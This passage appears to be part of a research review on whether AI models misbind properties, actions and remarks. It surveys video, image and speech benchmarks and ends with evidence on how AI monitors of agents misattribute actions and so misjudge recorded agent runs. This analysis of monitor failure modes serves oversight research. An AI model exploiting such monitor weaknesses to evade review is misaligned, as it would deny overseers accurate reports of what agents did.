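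The evidence on materials suggests that the model loses information late in processing. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe at layer 28 of 36 reduced false reports by about 11 points but increased missed materials by about 6 points, so some correct information was still present at that layer. Zhang and colleagues also report that the signal for the worst materials was very consistent in the middle layers and collapsed near the end. This evidence is weaker because their consistency measure would also be high if the model tended towards the same answer for every picture.

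Interference and weak signals could each cause some errors, and InstaBind-Lite gives some reason to treat them as separate causes. On its colour questions, misbinding rates varied far more between models than the rates of other errors did. If misreading colours caused both kinds of error, we would expect the two rates to correlate more closely.

To test this directly, researchers could show a model two versions of a photograph of a blue jacket beside a bag, changing only the bag from red to green, and ask whether the jacket is red. Interference predicts more false "yes" answers with the red bag, while a weak signal from the jacket predicts no difference. Under the weak-signal account, dimming or blurring the jacket should increase errors whatever the bag's colour. If the red bag matters mainly when the jacket is hard to see, weak signals make models more vulnerable to interference. Zhang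 and colleagues did not check whether the wrong property belonged to something else in the picture, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could then insert a correct position index into the trials that went wrong and ask for the jacket's colour. If faulty indices cause misbinding, this should fix a larger share of the answers that named the bag's colour than of the answers that named a colour not in the picture.

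## Do video models credit actions to the wrong person?

On film clips that show two people, most of the models tested credited one person's action to the other more often than guessing would explain. For one of the best open models, the excess was about 6 per cent of its answers. Some of these errors may come from a model seeing both actions but losing track of who did which, rather than from a mistaken belief about who did what. The main evidence comes from three benchmarks from September and November 2026. They test general-purpose models, not monitors in use, and one of them uses still pictures instead of video.

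In older benchmarks, a model could often find the right answer from the text alone. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) paired each of 949 images with a true caption and one that reversed the roles, such as "a man shouts at a woman" and "a woman shouts at a man". CLIP, the best of the image models, picked the true caption 68.6 per cent of the time. GPT-2, a language model that received only the captions, scored 76.9 per cent, because many reversed captions were absurd, such as one in which a ball throws a tennis player.

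*VILMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023) did the same with video. For example, it swapped the two people in a caption about a policeman holding a blond man against a wall. On a test that mixed such captions with others in which only the verb was wrong, 12 video models scored between 36 and 57 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for guessing. Two language models that never saw the videos scored 67 and 71 per cent.

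### Film clips with two people

*ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes its questions harder to answer from the words alone. It uses AVA, a collection of film footage labelled second by second with what each visible person is doing. A program turned the labels into 6,701 multiple-choice questions, each about a different short, silent clip from one of 64 films. Coloured boxes follow the people in question, so the model does not have to work out who a description refers to.

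The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the five tests, using a subset of 1,194 questions that people also answered. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on each test.

| What the model must report | Questions in full set | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one person's action changes | 194 | 84.5 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| What one of two people is doing | 2,000 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
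| Two things one person is doing at once | 2,000 | 94.0 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 52.4 |
| Who is talking, who is listening, and what else each is doing | 1,611 | 92.8 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 27.6 |
| Which of two people is watching someone | 896 | 89.6 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 |

The questions in the tests of changing and simultaneous actions are about a single person, so a model can get them wrong without mixing people up. The gaze test involves two people, but most models score so close to chance that they probably cannot recognize where people are looking.

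In the clearest test of misattribution, a red box follows one person and a blue box follows another, and the question is always what the person in the blue box is doing. One of the three wrong options, the trap, is the action of the person in the red box. Faure and colleagues checked the labels to confirm that the person in the blue box was doing none of the three at that moment.

The conversation test also offers swaps as wrong answers. If one person talks while throwing something and the other listens while watching, a wrong option may switch who talks and who listens, or who throws and who watches. But Faure and colleagues report counts of trap answers only for the questions about what one person is doing. Du, He and colleagues (2026) have since built *MSIU-Bench*, a larger set of questions about conversations in video, including who is speaking to whom.

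People did much better than any model. Four raters who had not worked on the benchmark answered its 1,194 questions, 250 of which asked what one of two people was doing. They got 231 of those 250 right, or 92.4 per cent, against 76.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. Only one rater answered each question, so we can't measure how often people agree. We also can't tell whether the 19 questions they missed were hard or had faulty labels.

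The human score also depends on how the researchers selected the questions. Faure and colleagues spent 14 rounds correcting or removing questions that people found unclear. In the pilot, people got only 53 per cent right, and 85.5 per cent of the questions about one of two people had an option marked wrong that was true of the person in the blue box. The final score of 92.4 per cent therefore applies to clips in which people can usually see the answer, not to arbitrary footage.

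The order of the best models is uncertain. On the same 250 questions, InternVL3.5-38B scored 72.8 per cent, between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-27B. On all 2,000 questions, Qwen3.5-27B was 2.25 points ahead of InternVL3.5-38B. Faure and colleagues found that a different selection of films could have reversed that lead.

The differences between model families are larger. On the full set, Qwen3.5 scored 66.0 per cent with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 67.7 per cent with 27 billion. Gemma-3-27B scored only 37.9 per cent, 10 points below Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from the next generation. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and none of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

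These results may overstate how well the models would do on ordinary recordings, which have no coloured boxes. Five models also answered the questions without the boxes, and all five did worse. Film directors also frame shots so that viewers can follow who is doing what, while a security camera or screen recorder captures whatever happens.

### How often do models choose the other person's action?

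Each question has three wrong options, one of which is the wrong person's action. A model that guesses evenly will choose that option in a third of its errors. Faure and colleagues report that, across all 2,000 questions, 13 of 16 open models chose it in more than a third of their errors and the other three chose it in less than a third. They conclude that most models systematically select the wrong person's action.

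The evidence is good for ten of the 13 models, which chose the trap in 40 to 53 per cent of their errors. InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-4B were only 2 and 3 points above a third, differences that could easily arise by chance with roughly 900 and 700 errors. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the trap in only 28.1 per cent of its errors. There are no such figures for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

A model that makes few errors may choose the trap answer in most of them and still rarely misattribute an action. The table below therefore gives percentages of all answers, rather than of errors, for seven of the models, calculated from their accuracy and trap shares. The last column corrects for guessing, as in experiments on people, by subtracting half of the other wrong answers from the trap answers.

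| Model | Correct | Trap | Other two wrong options | Trap answers beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 5.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.5 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 11.4 | 24.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.0 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 | 12.0 | 30.6 | −3.3 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.7 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34.0 | 34.2 | 31.7 | 18.4 |

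Qwen3.5-27B answered 32.3 per cent of the questions wrongly. It chose the trap in 45.0 per cent of those cases, or 14.5 per cent of all its answers. The correction lowers this to about 5.7 per cent, so counting every trap answer as a misattribution would make the problem look about two and a half times as large as it is.

Even the corrected figure may be too high, because it assumes that a model that has not understood the clip is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. When Faure and colleagues replaced the video with a blank one, InternVL3.5-38B still chose the right option 43.3 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 41.5 per cent, although three other models scored between 23 and 34 per cent. Presumably some actions are much more common in films than others. The right answer and the trap both describe something someone was doing at that moment, so a preference for common actions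 could favour both. The share of trap answers with the blank video would show how large this effect is, but Faure and colleagues report only the accuracy.

The figure could also be too low, because the clips show up to seven people and only two have boxes. If one of the remaining wrong options is true of a third person, a model that chooses it has misattributed an action, but that answer counts as an ordinary error. The correction then subtracts it as if it were a guess.

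In a small trial on sport, Faure and colleagues generated 500 similar questions from 120 volleyball videos and tested three models on them. The models answered 48 to 58 per cent correctly, about as well as on films, but chose the trap in only 16 to 24 per cent of their errors, compared with 38 to 41 per cent on films. Nobody checked the volleyball questions by hand, so some may have had faulty options. The difference may also arise because volleyball moves look alike, which would lead models to confuse them and choose the other wrong options more often. Either way, models that favour the other person's action on film clips may not do so on other kinds of video.

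### Swapped actions and lost ownership

Suppose a clip shows one person carrying a box while another watches. A model may conclude that the watcher is carrying the box, which is a true swap. Or it may register that someone is carrying and someone is watching, but not who is doing which, and guess when it has to answer. Either failure can lead it to choose the trap option.

To see how far the scores can separate these cases, divide the questions into four groups. The model knows who did what on a share *p* of them and has swapped the two people on a share *s*. On a share *u* it has lost track of whose action was whose and picks one of the two at random, and on a share *g* it guesses evenly among all four options. Then

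correct = *p* + *u*/2 + *g*/4

trap = *s* + *u*/2 + *g*/4

other two wrong options = *g*/2

Subtracting half of the last line from the second leaves *s* + *u*/2, which is the excess in the table. For Qwen3.5-27B it is 5.7 per cent. This could come entirely from swapping the two people on 5.7 per cent of the questions, or entirely from picking between them at random on about 11 per cent. In the second case, half of the random picks would be correct by luck, and the model would have identified who did what without luck on about 53 per cent of the questions instead of 59.

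Subtracting the rate of trap answers from the rate of correct ones gives *p* − *s*. LLaVA-Video-7B, the weakest model in the table, chose the right person's action 34.0 per cent of the time and the other person's 34.2 per cent, so *p* and *s* must be almost equal. Both are probably close to zero, since it would be an odd coincidence for two larger values to match so closely. If so, the model often recognised the two actions but could not tell who was doing which. Faure and colleagues note that the version they ran averages neighbouring parts of each frame, which might blur the boxes, but they did not test whether this is the cause.

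The distinction matters for a monitor because a model that has lost track of who did what could choose an answer like the "neither" option in the test by Park and colleagues, if its instructions allow one. Nothing would lead it to choose that answer when it has swapped two people.

One way to tell whether a model has swapped two people's actions or lost track of who did what is to ask about both people in the same clip. A model that has swapped them will give each person the other's action, while one that has lost track may well give both the same action. Faure and colleagues asked about only one person per clip. They retested four models after exchanging the colours of the boxes, while still asking about the same person, and 8 to 22 per cent of the answers changed. If a model had consistently linked each person to an action, its answers should not have changed with the colours, so the changes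 suggest that at least some answers were closer to guesses. But the figure covers all answers, and the trap answers may have been more stable than the rest.

### Role reversal in pictures and sentences

A test with only two possible answers makes consistent swaps easier to detect. If a model can't tell which of two people is acting, it will name the right one about half the time. A score far below 50 per cent means it consistently swaps the two people.

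*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) used this format with still pictures. Its 192 generated images show a man in a red shirt and a man in a blue one, with 16 images for each of 12 actions, such as pushing, feeding and photographing. The images vary in which man is acting and which side he stands on. Eight open models correctly named the man performing the action in 91.7 to 100 per cent of the images.

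Most of the mistakes involved chasing. InternVL3.5-8B named the right man in only 1 of the 16 chasing images, so it was consistently reversing the roles rather than guessing. Perhaps it took the man in front to be the one acting. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 were right in 9 of 16, about what guessing would produce. A still picture of two running men may not show clearly who is chasing whom. Abtahi and Maksud left chasing out of their main analysis for the four models that had the most trouble with it.

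On the other 11 actions, every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the errors on film clips do not come from a general inability to identify who is acting. Each generated image shows one action and two people in contrasting colours, whereas the people in the clips do different things at once, sometimes with several others present.

The models had much more trouble comparing a picture with a sentence. Abtahi and Maksud wrote sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, half of which put the person acted upon first, as in "Blue is pushed by red." The models had to name the man acting in the picture, name the man acting in the sentence, and say whether the sentence described the picture correctly.

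When Japanese sentences named the person acted upon first, InternVL3.5-8B was right about the picture 99.4 per cent of the time and about the sentence 100 per cent of the time, but it was right about whether they matched only 54.5 per cent of the time. A program that compared the model's first two answers would have judged 99.4 per cent of the cases correctly. The 44.9-point gap between the program's accuracy and the model's is the largest that Abtahi and Maksud report among models that did not give the same verdict almost every time.

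Most of that gap reflects a bias towards answering "yes". InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4 per cent of the true sentences but also 90.3 per cent of the false ones. When Abtahi and Maksud required a stronger preference for "yes", with a threshold chosen on other actions, accuracy rose from 54.5 to 87.8 per cent. This closed about three-quarters of the gap, so the model must have retained a lot of information about who was acting. Without the stricter threshold, a monitor with the same bias would approve nearly any report that named the right action, even if it named the wrong agent.

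Some models also reversed the roles when they read a sentence without a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified who was acting in only 4 of 24 passive English sentences, apparently because it took the first person mentioned to be the one acting. It did much better on the same sentences when comparing them with a picture, so its answers depended on the task as well as the grammar. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B read every such sentence correctly in all six languages, and Qwen3-VL-32B was also nearly perfect at matching sentences to pictures.

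### Hands, tools and targets

*EgoSPARK* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on video from cameras that people wore during everyday tasks. The hands always belong to the wearer, so a model cannot pick the wrong person. It can still confuse the tool with the target (the object the tool acts on) or credit an action to the wrong hand.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues told two open models when each event happened and where every hand and object was, then asked them to identify the tool and the target. Qwen3.6-27B got 83.5 per cent of about 3,000 tools and targets right, and GLM-4.6V-Flash got 72.2 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B swapped the tool and the target in 502 of its 503 errors, and GLM-4.6V-Flash did so in 841 of its 845.

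The format allowed almost no mistake other than a swap, so these counts are weaker evidence of swapping than they look. There were only three roles (hand, tool and target), and a model that gets a knife's role wrong is unlikely to call it a hand. Targets also outnumbered tools by about six to one, so calling every object a target would have been right 86 per cent of the time, more often than either model was. That rule would have missed every tool, though, so the models did distinguish the roles to some extent. Their most common error was to call a target a tool.

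Newer commercial models made fewer such errors when they had to find the objects themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the wrong role to 9.7 per cent of the tools and targets it located correctly, Gemini 3.8 Flash to 12.4 per cent of those it located, and Qwen3.6-27B to 25.5 per cent. But GPT-6.1 Sol located less than a third of all the hands, tools and targets in the videos, and those may have been the easy ones.

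Grouping errors are closer to misattribution. Kim and colleagues looked at moments when two or more things were happening at once, such as one hand parting a section of hair while the other combed it. They pooled results from 11 models and kept only the 286 reported interactions in which the model had given every hand and object the right location and role. In 76 of these (27 per cent), the model still grouped the hands and objects wrongly.

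In 40 of the 76 cases, the model left out a hand or an object, which is an omission rather than misbinding. In the other 36, about 13 per cent of the 286, it merged hands or objects from separate interactions. In the comb scene, Qwen3.8-27B reported a single interaction in which both hands used the comb on the hair, crediting the left hand with something only the right hand had done.

Giving the models more information did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.6V-Flash the correct location and role of every hand and object, so the models only had to group them. At moments with several interactions, the models scored 0.28 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and misplaced items. A simple rule that assigned each object to the hand whose box overlapped it most scored about 0.40 on the same items.

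## Do models credit remarks to the wrong speaker in conversations?

Transcription software can put a remark under the wrong speaker, and a language model can credit a remark to the wrong person even when the transcript is correct. In one recent comparison, transcription systems gave 4 to 12 per cent of the speaking time in office meetings to the wrong speaker. Small language models often could not tell who had said something even with correct speaker labels, while stronger models made far fewer mistakes. This evidence comes from tests of general-purpose models and transcription services in 2025 and 2026, not from monitors in use.

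### Measuring errors in a transcript

To transcribe a meeting, software has to recognise the words, split the audio by speaker and decide who each speaker is. The usual quality measure, word error rate (WER), covers only the words. It is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) also accounts for the speakers. In this example, the software recognised every word but mislabelled the third line.

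| Line | Words | Real speaker | Label in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I deleted the invoices | Ana | Speaker 1 |
| 2 | Who approved that | Ben | Speaker 2 |
| 3 | Nobody did | Ana | Speaker 2 |
| 4 | I will restore them | Ben | Speaker 2 |

The WER is 0. To calculate cpWER, a program joins all the words under each label, tries every way of matching labels to people, and keeps the match with the fewest errors. Here the best match is Speaker 1 with Ana and Speaker 2 with Ben. Ana's words then lack "nobody did", and Ben's have it as an extra:

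cpWER = (0 substituted + 2 missing + 2 extra) / 13 ≈ 31%

A word credited to the wrong speaker therefore usually counts as two errors. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that because cpWER joins each speaker's words before scoring, it doesn't penalize differences in how systems split remarks. If Ben says "hmm" while Ana is talking, one system may split her remark in two and another may not, and cpWER counts both versions as correct.

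But cpWER finds the best match separately for each recording. Suppose the software perfectly transcribes two meetings with the same four lines, but labels Ana Speaker 1 in the first and Speaker 2 in the second. Both transcripts have a cpWER of 0, yet a search for everything Speaker 1 said would return Ana's words from one meeting and Ben's from the other. If a single match has to cover both meetings, every line in one of them is credited to the wrong speaker, which gives 14 errors in 26 words (54 per cent).

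### Lasting identity across meetings

Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, compared eight systems using this stricter score, which they call speaker-identified cpWER. Five were commercial services, two were open academic systems, and one, ThyVoice, was their own. The other seven used the same additional service to recognise returning speakers by their voiceprints (numerical descriptions of a voice).

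The systems transcribed 129 office meetings with 12 speakers in total, first from the original recordings and then with added noise. They also transcribed two dinner parties with four guests each, cut into pieces of about five minutes. The table leaves out the results with added noise. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| System | Office meetings, scored separately | Office meetings, one identity throughout | Dinner parties, scored separately | Dinner parties, one identity throughout |
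|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 74.2 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5 | 44.8 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2 | 48.3 | 63.8 | 77.4 |
| Deepgram | 55.1 | 58.7 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| OpenAI | 47.2 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| SE-DiCoW | 25.6 | 32.2 | 56.9 | 83.9 |
| WhisperX | 50.0 | 50.4 | 67.4 | 86.1 |

At the dinner parties, ElevenLabs had the lowest error rate when each piece was scored separately, but its rate rose by 30 points when each guest had to keep one identity. ThyVoice's rate rose by 1.5 points. ThyVoice's small lead over ElevenLabs in the office meetings means little, because ElevenLabs scored from 34.6 to 37.6 in three identical runs.

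The increases also include cases in which one person receives several identities, so they do not measure the rate of misattribution. ElevenLabs created 27 identities for the 8 dinner guests, and PyannoteAI created 75 for the 12 people in the office meetings. Splitting a person this way hides part of what they said but does not credit it to anyone else. Misattribution happens when the software merges two people, and the number of identities does not show how often that happened.

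Speaker confusion is a more direct measure. It is the share of speaking time that a system assigns to the wrong person within a recording. It ranged from 4 to 12 per cent in the original office meetings and from 7 to 15 per cent with added noise. For ElevenLabs, it rose from 5 per cent in the office to 20 per cent at the dinner parties.

Overlapping speech is one cause of these errors. About 30 per cent of the speech in the office meetings overlaps, and many services assign each word to a single speaker. In a test on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues let overlapping speech into the audio that ThyVoice used to recognise people. The error rate rose from 41 to 68 per cent when each person had to keep one identity across all the meetings, but hardly changed when the meetings were scored separately. A system can therefore transcribe a meeting as well as before and still misidentify the speakers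 more often. Errors may be more common in real use, because the researchers simulated repeated encounters by processing recordings in a fixed order rather than recording the same people over weeks.

According to *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025), software may also join a brief remark by one person to a longer one by someone else and label both with a single name. The brief remark may be the important one, such as "yes, do it". *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcription and summaries, gives an example in which errors with names in the transcript led to action items for the wrong person.

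### Reading a transcript with correct labels

A model that reads a transcript with correct speaker labels only has to use them. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,873 questions about conversations lasting roughly one to three minutes. The conversations came from dinner parties, business meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and two-person dialogues. Some questions asked for a detail that a particular speaker had mentioned, such as a place or a number. Others asked whether the same person had said or done two different things, so guessing would be right about half the time.

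The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three language models. DiariZen splits the audio by speaker, and Whisper recognises the words.

| Language model | Transcript | What was said | Same speaker or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | 95.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AssemblyAI | 91.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DiariZen and Whisper | 78.6 | 56.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Correct | 87.2 | 54.1 |
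| Mistral 7B | DiariZen and Whisper | 76.7 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 24B | DiariZen and Whisper | 80.7 | 65.4 |

Replacing the transcript from DiariZen and Whisper with a correct one raised Llama's score by 17 points on questions about what was said, but by less than 2 points on questions about whether the speaker was the same. Mistral 7B did slightly worse on the speaker questions with the correct transcript. Kwon and colleagues suggest that better transcripts and speaker labels help a model understand who said what. But AssemblyAI's transcript improved only Llama's answers about what was said, so the benefit probably came from more accurate words.

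The raw scores understate the gap between knowing what was said and who said it, because a model can get half of the speaker questions right by guessing. If true and false answers are equally common and the model guesses evenly when it does not know, the share it knows is twice its accuracy, minus 100 per cent. With the correct transcript, Llama knew who spoke in about 16 per cent of cases and what was said in 96 per cent. For Mistral 24B, the figures were 31 and 81 per cent.

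Kwon and colleagues conclude that models fail to track speakers even with accurate transcripts, but their results support this only for two small models. They also conclude that larger models are unlikely to solve the problem. That is doubtful, because moving from Mistral 7B to Mistral 24B improved the speaker score by 10 points, far more than any change of transcript did. They did not test the larger model with the correct transcript. They report no human score either, so some of the errors may reflect unclear questions.

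Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model, did somewhat better on the same speaker questions. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) found that it answered 65 per cent correctly with the right speaker labels and 53 per cent without labels. They also built a test, SpeakerBind, in which 2 to 10 people take turns talking to the same assistant. The users discuss the same topics but report different facts, so if several of them mention their hobbies, the model needs the labels to tell whose hobby is pottery.

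Qwen3.5-9B answered 72 per cent of these questions correctly with correct labels and 24 per cent without labels. With correct labels, it did worst, at 57 per cent, on questions that asked for everything one person had said on a topic. Answers to those questions are also wrong if they miss an item.

Xu, Zheng and Harwath then replaced the text labels with codes computed from each speaker's voice, which worked almost as well (70 per cent). When they moved the relevant statements to other speakers' codes, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. Attribution errors in a transcript will therefore tend to carry over into the model's answer. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that models can compensate for some such errors when they write summaries, presumably because the content often reveals the speaker, but SpeakerBind removes most of those clues.

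Stronger models make much better use of speaker labels. In *MP-Bench*, Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-3.1-Pro about discussions among three synthetic voices. It answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly from a transcript with anonymous speaker labels, 73 per cent from the audio and 5 per cent from a transcript without labels.

The model scored 14 points lower on the audio than on the labelled transcript, which is roughly how much accuracy it loses when it has to recognise the words and speakers itself. The loss would probably be larger in a real meeting, because these recordings had clearly different voices, no background noise and no overlapping speech. The scores with and without labels are less informative by themselves, because Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a language model could answer with the speakers' names but not without them.

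### Meeting assistants and summaries

Misattribution also seems to be uncommon when strong models answer ordinary questions about a meeting. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models as meeting assistants on 20 written transcripts. A program generated questions, learned which kinds the models answered poorly and asked more of those. An answer counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for either faithfulness to the transcript or completeness. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2 per cent of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3 per cent. Only 19 to 39 per cent of each model's failures scored 2 or less, so most were mild.

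Speaker misattribution made up 16 per cent of all these failures, and a larger share in the weaker models. It must therefore have affected less than about 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2-chat's answers (16 per cent of its 5.2 per cent failure rate). The program searched for difficult questions, so the rate in normal use may be lower. But the model that judged the answers caught only 81 per cent of failures in a separate check, so it may have missed some here too.

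Summarising a conversation gives a model more chances to credit a remark to the wrong speaker, because it has to turn "I" and "you" into names or roles. In an example from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), an assistant suggests a recipe and the user replies that it sounds very yummy, but a faulty summary attributes that opinion to the assistant. For the study, people checked Llama-3.3-70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a user and an assistant. About 24 per cent of the summaries either swapped the speakers or put their turns in the wrong order. That is a high rate for conversations between two clearly labelled speakers, although it does not show how many of the errors were swaps.

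A related error, presenting something a speaker said as fact, appeared in 21 per cent of the summaries. If an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, the summary should report only that it said so, because the transcript does not show whether it looked one up. A monitor that makes this error could report that an agent deleted a folder when the agent only claimed to have deleted it. Quoted speech raises the same problem. If Ana says "Ben told me to delete it", that is her remark about Ben, not an instruction from him. None of these tests scores quoted speech separately.

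Larger groups make it easier to confuse people who say similar things. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* found that when several people discuss the same topic, a model may summarise their contributions too generally to preserve the differences between them. There is less evidence on written group chats. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) examined how a model interpreted chats in which groups chose a restaurant. The model judged individuals to be more cooperative than they were, overestimating how actively they made suggestions and how positively they responded. The study does not measure how often the model credited a suggestion to the wrong person.

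### Guessing the speaker from the words

Some models take audio directly instead of a transcript, so they could identify speakers by voice. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by asking 20 speech models 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 clips from meetings and online videos. Nearly half of the questions came in pairs, with one about the original clip and the other about a copy in which a synthetic version of another participant's voice spoke one of the lines. The words stayed the same but the right answer changed, so a model that ignored the voices would get at least one question wrong in each pair.

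The table shows results for five models, as percentages. In the voice-matching questions, the model received five voice samples and chose the one that belonged to the speaker of a given line. In the identity questions, it chose which of five remarks came from the same person as another remark.

| Model | Voice matching | Identity, original clip | Identity, both clips right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.1 | 96.2 | 47.6 |
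| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.9 | 91.9 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 60.3 | 80.0 | 15.7 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 41.0 | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct | 26.1 | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Qwen3-Omni could barely match voices but still correctly answered 60 per cent of the identity questions about the original clips. It must have relied mostly on the content, for example by working out that the person who answered a question was probably not the one who asked it. Conversations contain many such clues. When Xu, Zheng and Harwath gave GPT-5.6-terra unlabelled transcripts of 120 conversations, it estimated the number of participants to within one for 72 per cent of them.

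Gemini-3.1-Pro was right about both clips in 47.6 per cent of pairs and wrong about the original in only 3.8 per cent, so its accuracy on the altered clips was between 47.6 and 51.4 per cent. It used the voices, or it would have got almost all of the altered clips wrong. But it still failed on about half of them despite matching voices very well in the separate test, which suggests that the words often outweighed the voice.

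The altered lines may also have been harder to recognise because they were synthetic, even though people checked that each sounded like the intended speaker. To test this, researchers could recreate the same lines in a synthetic copy of the original speaker's voice. If the words mislead the model, rather than the synthetic audio, its answers should stay correct.

Reliance on content matters most when someone says something out of character. Suppose Ana usually argues for keeping records and Ben for clearing them out, but Ana proposes deleting the invoices. A model that identifies speakers by content will credit the proposal to Ben. It could be right about nearly every other remark, so its average accuracy would look good, but it is especially important for a monitor to report unusual proposals correctly. People who forget who said something make a similar guess when they rely on the speaker's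 group.

Sometimes only the voice shows who is speaking. Lee and colleagues used recordings in which two people describe their preferences and one of them then asks, "What is my favourite city?" Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct answered 61 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two people's preferences.

The same weakness can affect the transcript if a model fills in missing speaker names based on what was said. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a model this way to identify speakers in public meetings. The model agreed with research assistants on whether the speaker belonged to the government for 87 per cent of 1,300 speakers. But the assistants also worked only from the transcripts, so a resident who talked like an official could have misled both.

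## Do monitors of AI agents credit an action to the wrong agent, account or window?

Very little direct evidence exists on this. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, test general-purpose models as judges of recorded agent runs rather than deployed monitors. Most measure whether a judge can tell if an agent succeeded, or which agent was to blame for a failure. A judge can get either wrong without misattributing any action, so these error rates don't measure misbinding. But even rare misattributions could cause trouble, because a monitor may make thousands of attributions for every real violation. Logs that record who took each action can prevent many of these errors, but some logs don't identify the agent.

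### Judging one agent

Lù and colleagues designed their grading tasks in pairs. People recorded themselves carrying out two similar instructions, and the researchers then swapped the instructions to produce records of competent, finished work that did not match the request. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B rated about 99 per cent of the records successful, whether or not they matched. A judge has to check the details against the instruction to do better. Misbinding could cause a wrong verdict on these tasks, but so could several other mistakes.

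It is hard to tell whether a wrong verdict came from misbinding. One recording of work in the project tool Trello and the messaging app Slack included an unrequested post to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted the work, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Claude may have matched the message to the wrong channel, which would be misbinding, but it may also have overlooked the post or thought it harmless.

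A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 90 per cent of the mismatched records in the harder set. But across the whole benchmark, when the fault was a harmful side effect, it both rejected the record and named the right type of fault only 24 per cent of the time. A judge that wrongly believed a file had gone to a stranger would still get credit for rejecting a record with some other fault.

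*CUARewardBench* looks more closely at why judges fail. It sorts 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V-106B, the best single judge in its tests of whether agents succeeded:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 |
| Misreading a screenshot | 16 |
| Misunderstanding an action | 9 |
| Not knowing the software | 8 |
| Evidence not visible in any screenshot | 1 |

Errors that credit something to the wrong window or field have no separate category, so they could be among the first three. The nine misunderstood actions are the most relevant, because the judge had to work out what the agent did by comparing consecutive screenshots. In the published example, however, the judge missed an action rather than crediting it to the wrong party. The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, and the judge concluded that it had not confirmed.

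Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, have a category for misbinding called "wrong association". They labelled 270 failed runs by agents that operated computers or acted in simulated physical environments. In one run, a worksheet graded part of a reimbursement claim B, but the agent read the grade as an A and claimed too much money. This was a misreading, because the agent had looked at the correct part of the claim. If it had read the B correctly but applied it to another part, the error would have been a wrong association.

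These labels describe the agents' mistakes, not the judges', but they show how well a judge can recognise misbinding and other errors. With tools to search the records and open the screenshots, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right kind of error, out of nine, in 33 per cent of the runs. When the researchers removed the images, it did so in 27 per cent. The score covers all nine kinds, so the judge may be better or worse at recognising wrong associations in particular.

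GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at citing evidence than at connecting events correctly. When it explained how an error had led to the final failure, the links it described scored 85 out of 100 for support in the record but 3 for agreement with the human annotators. The events it listed scored 15 for agreement. This resembles a report that contains only real events but connects them wrongly. The agreement scoring was harsh, though, because an event counted only if it matched the annotators' choice of both step and type of processing. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to grade the support for its own explanations, so the score of 85 may be too generous.

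### Blame among several agents

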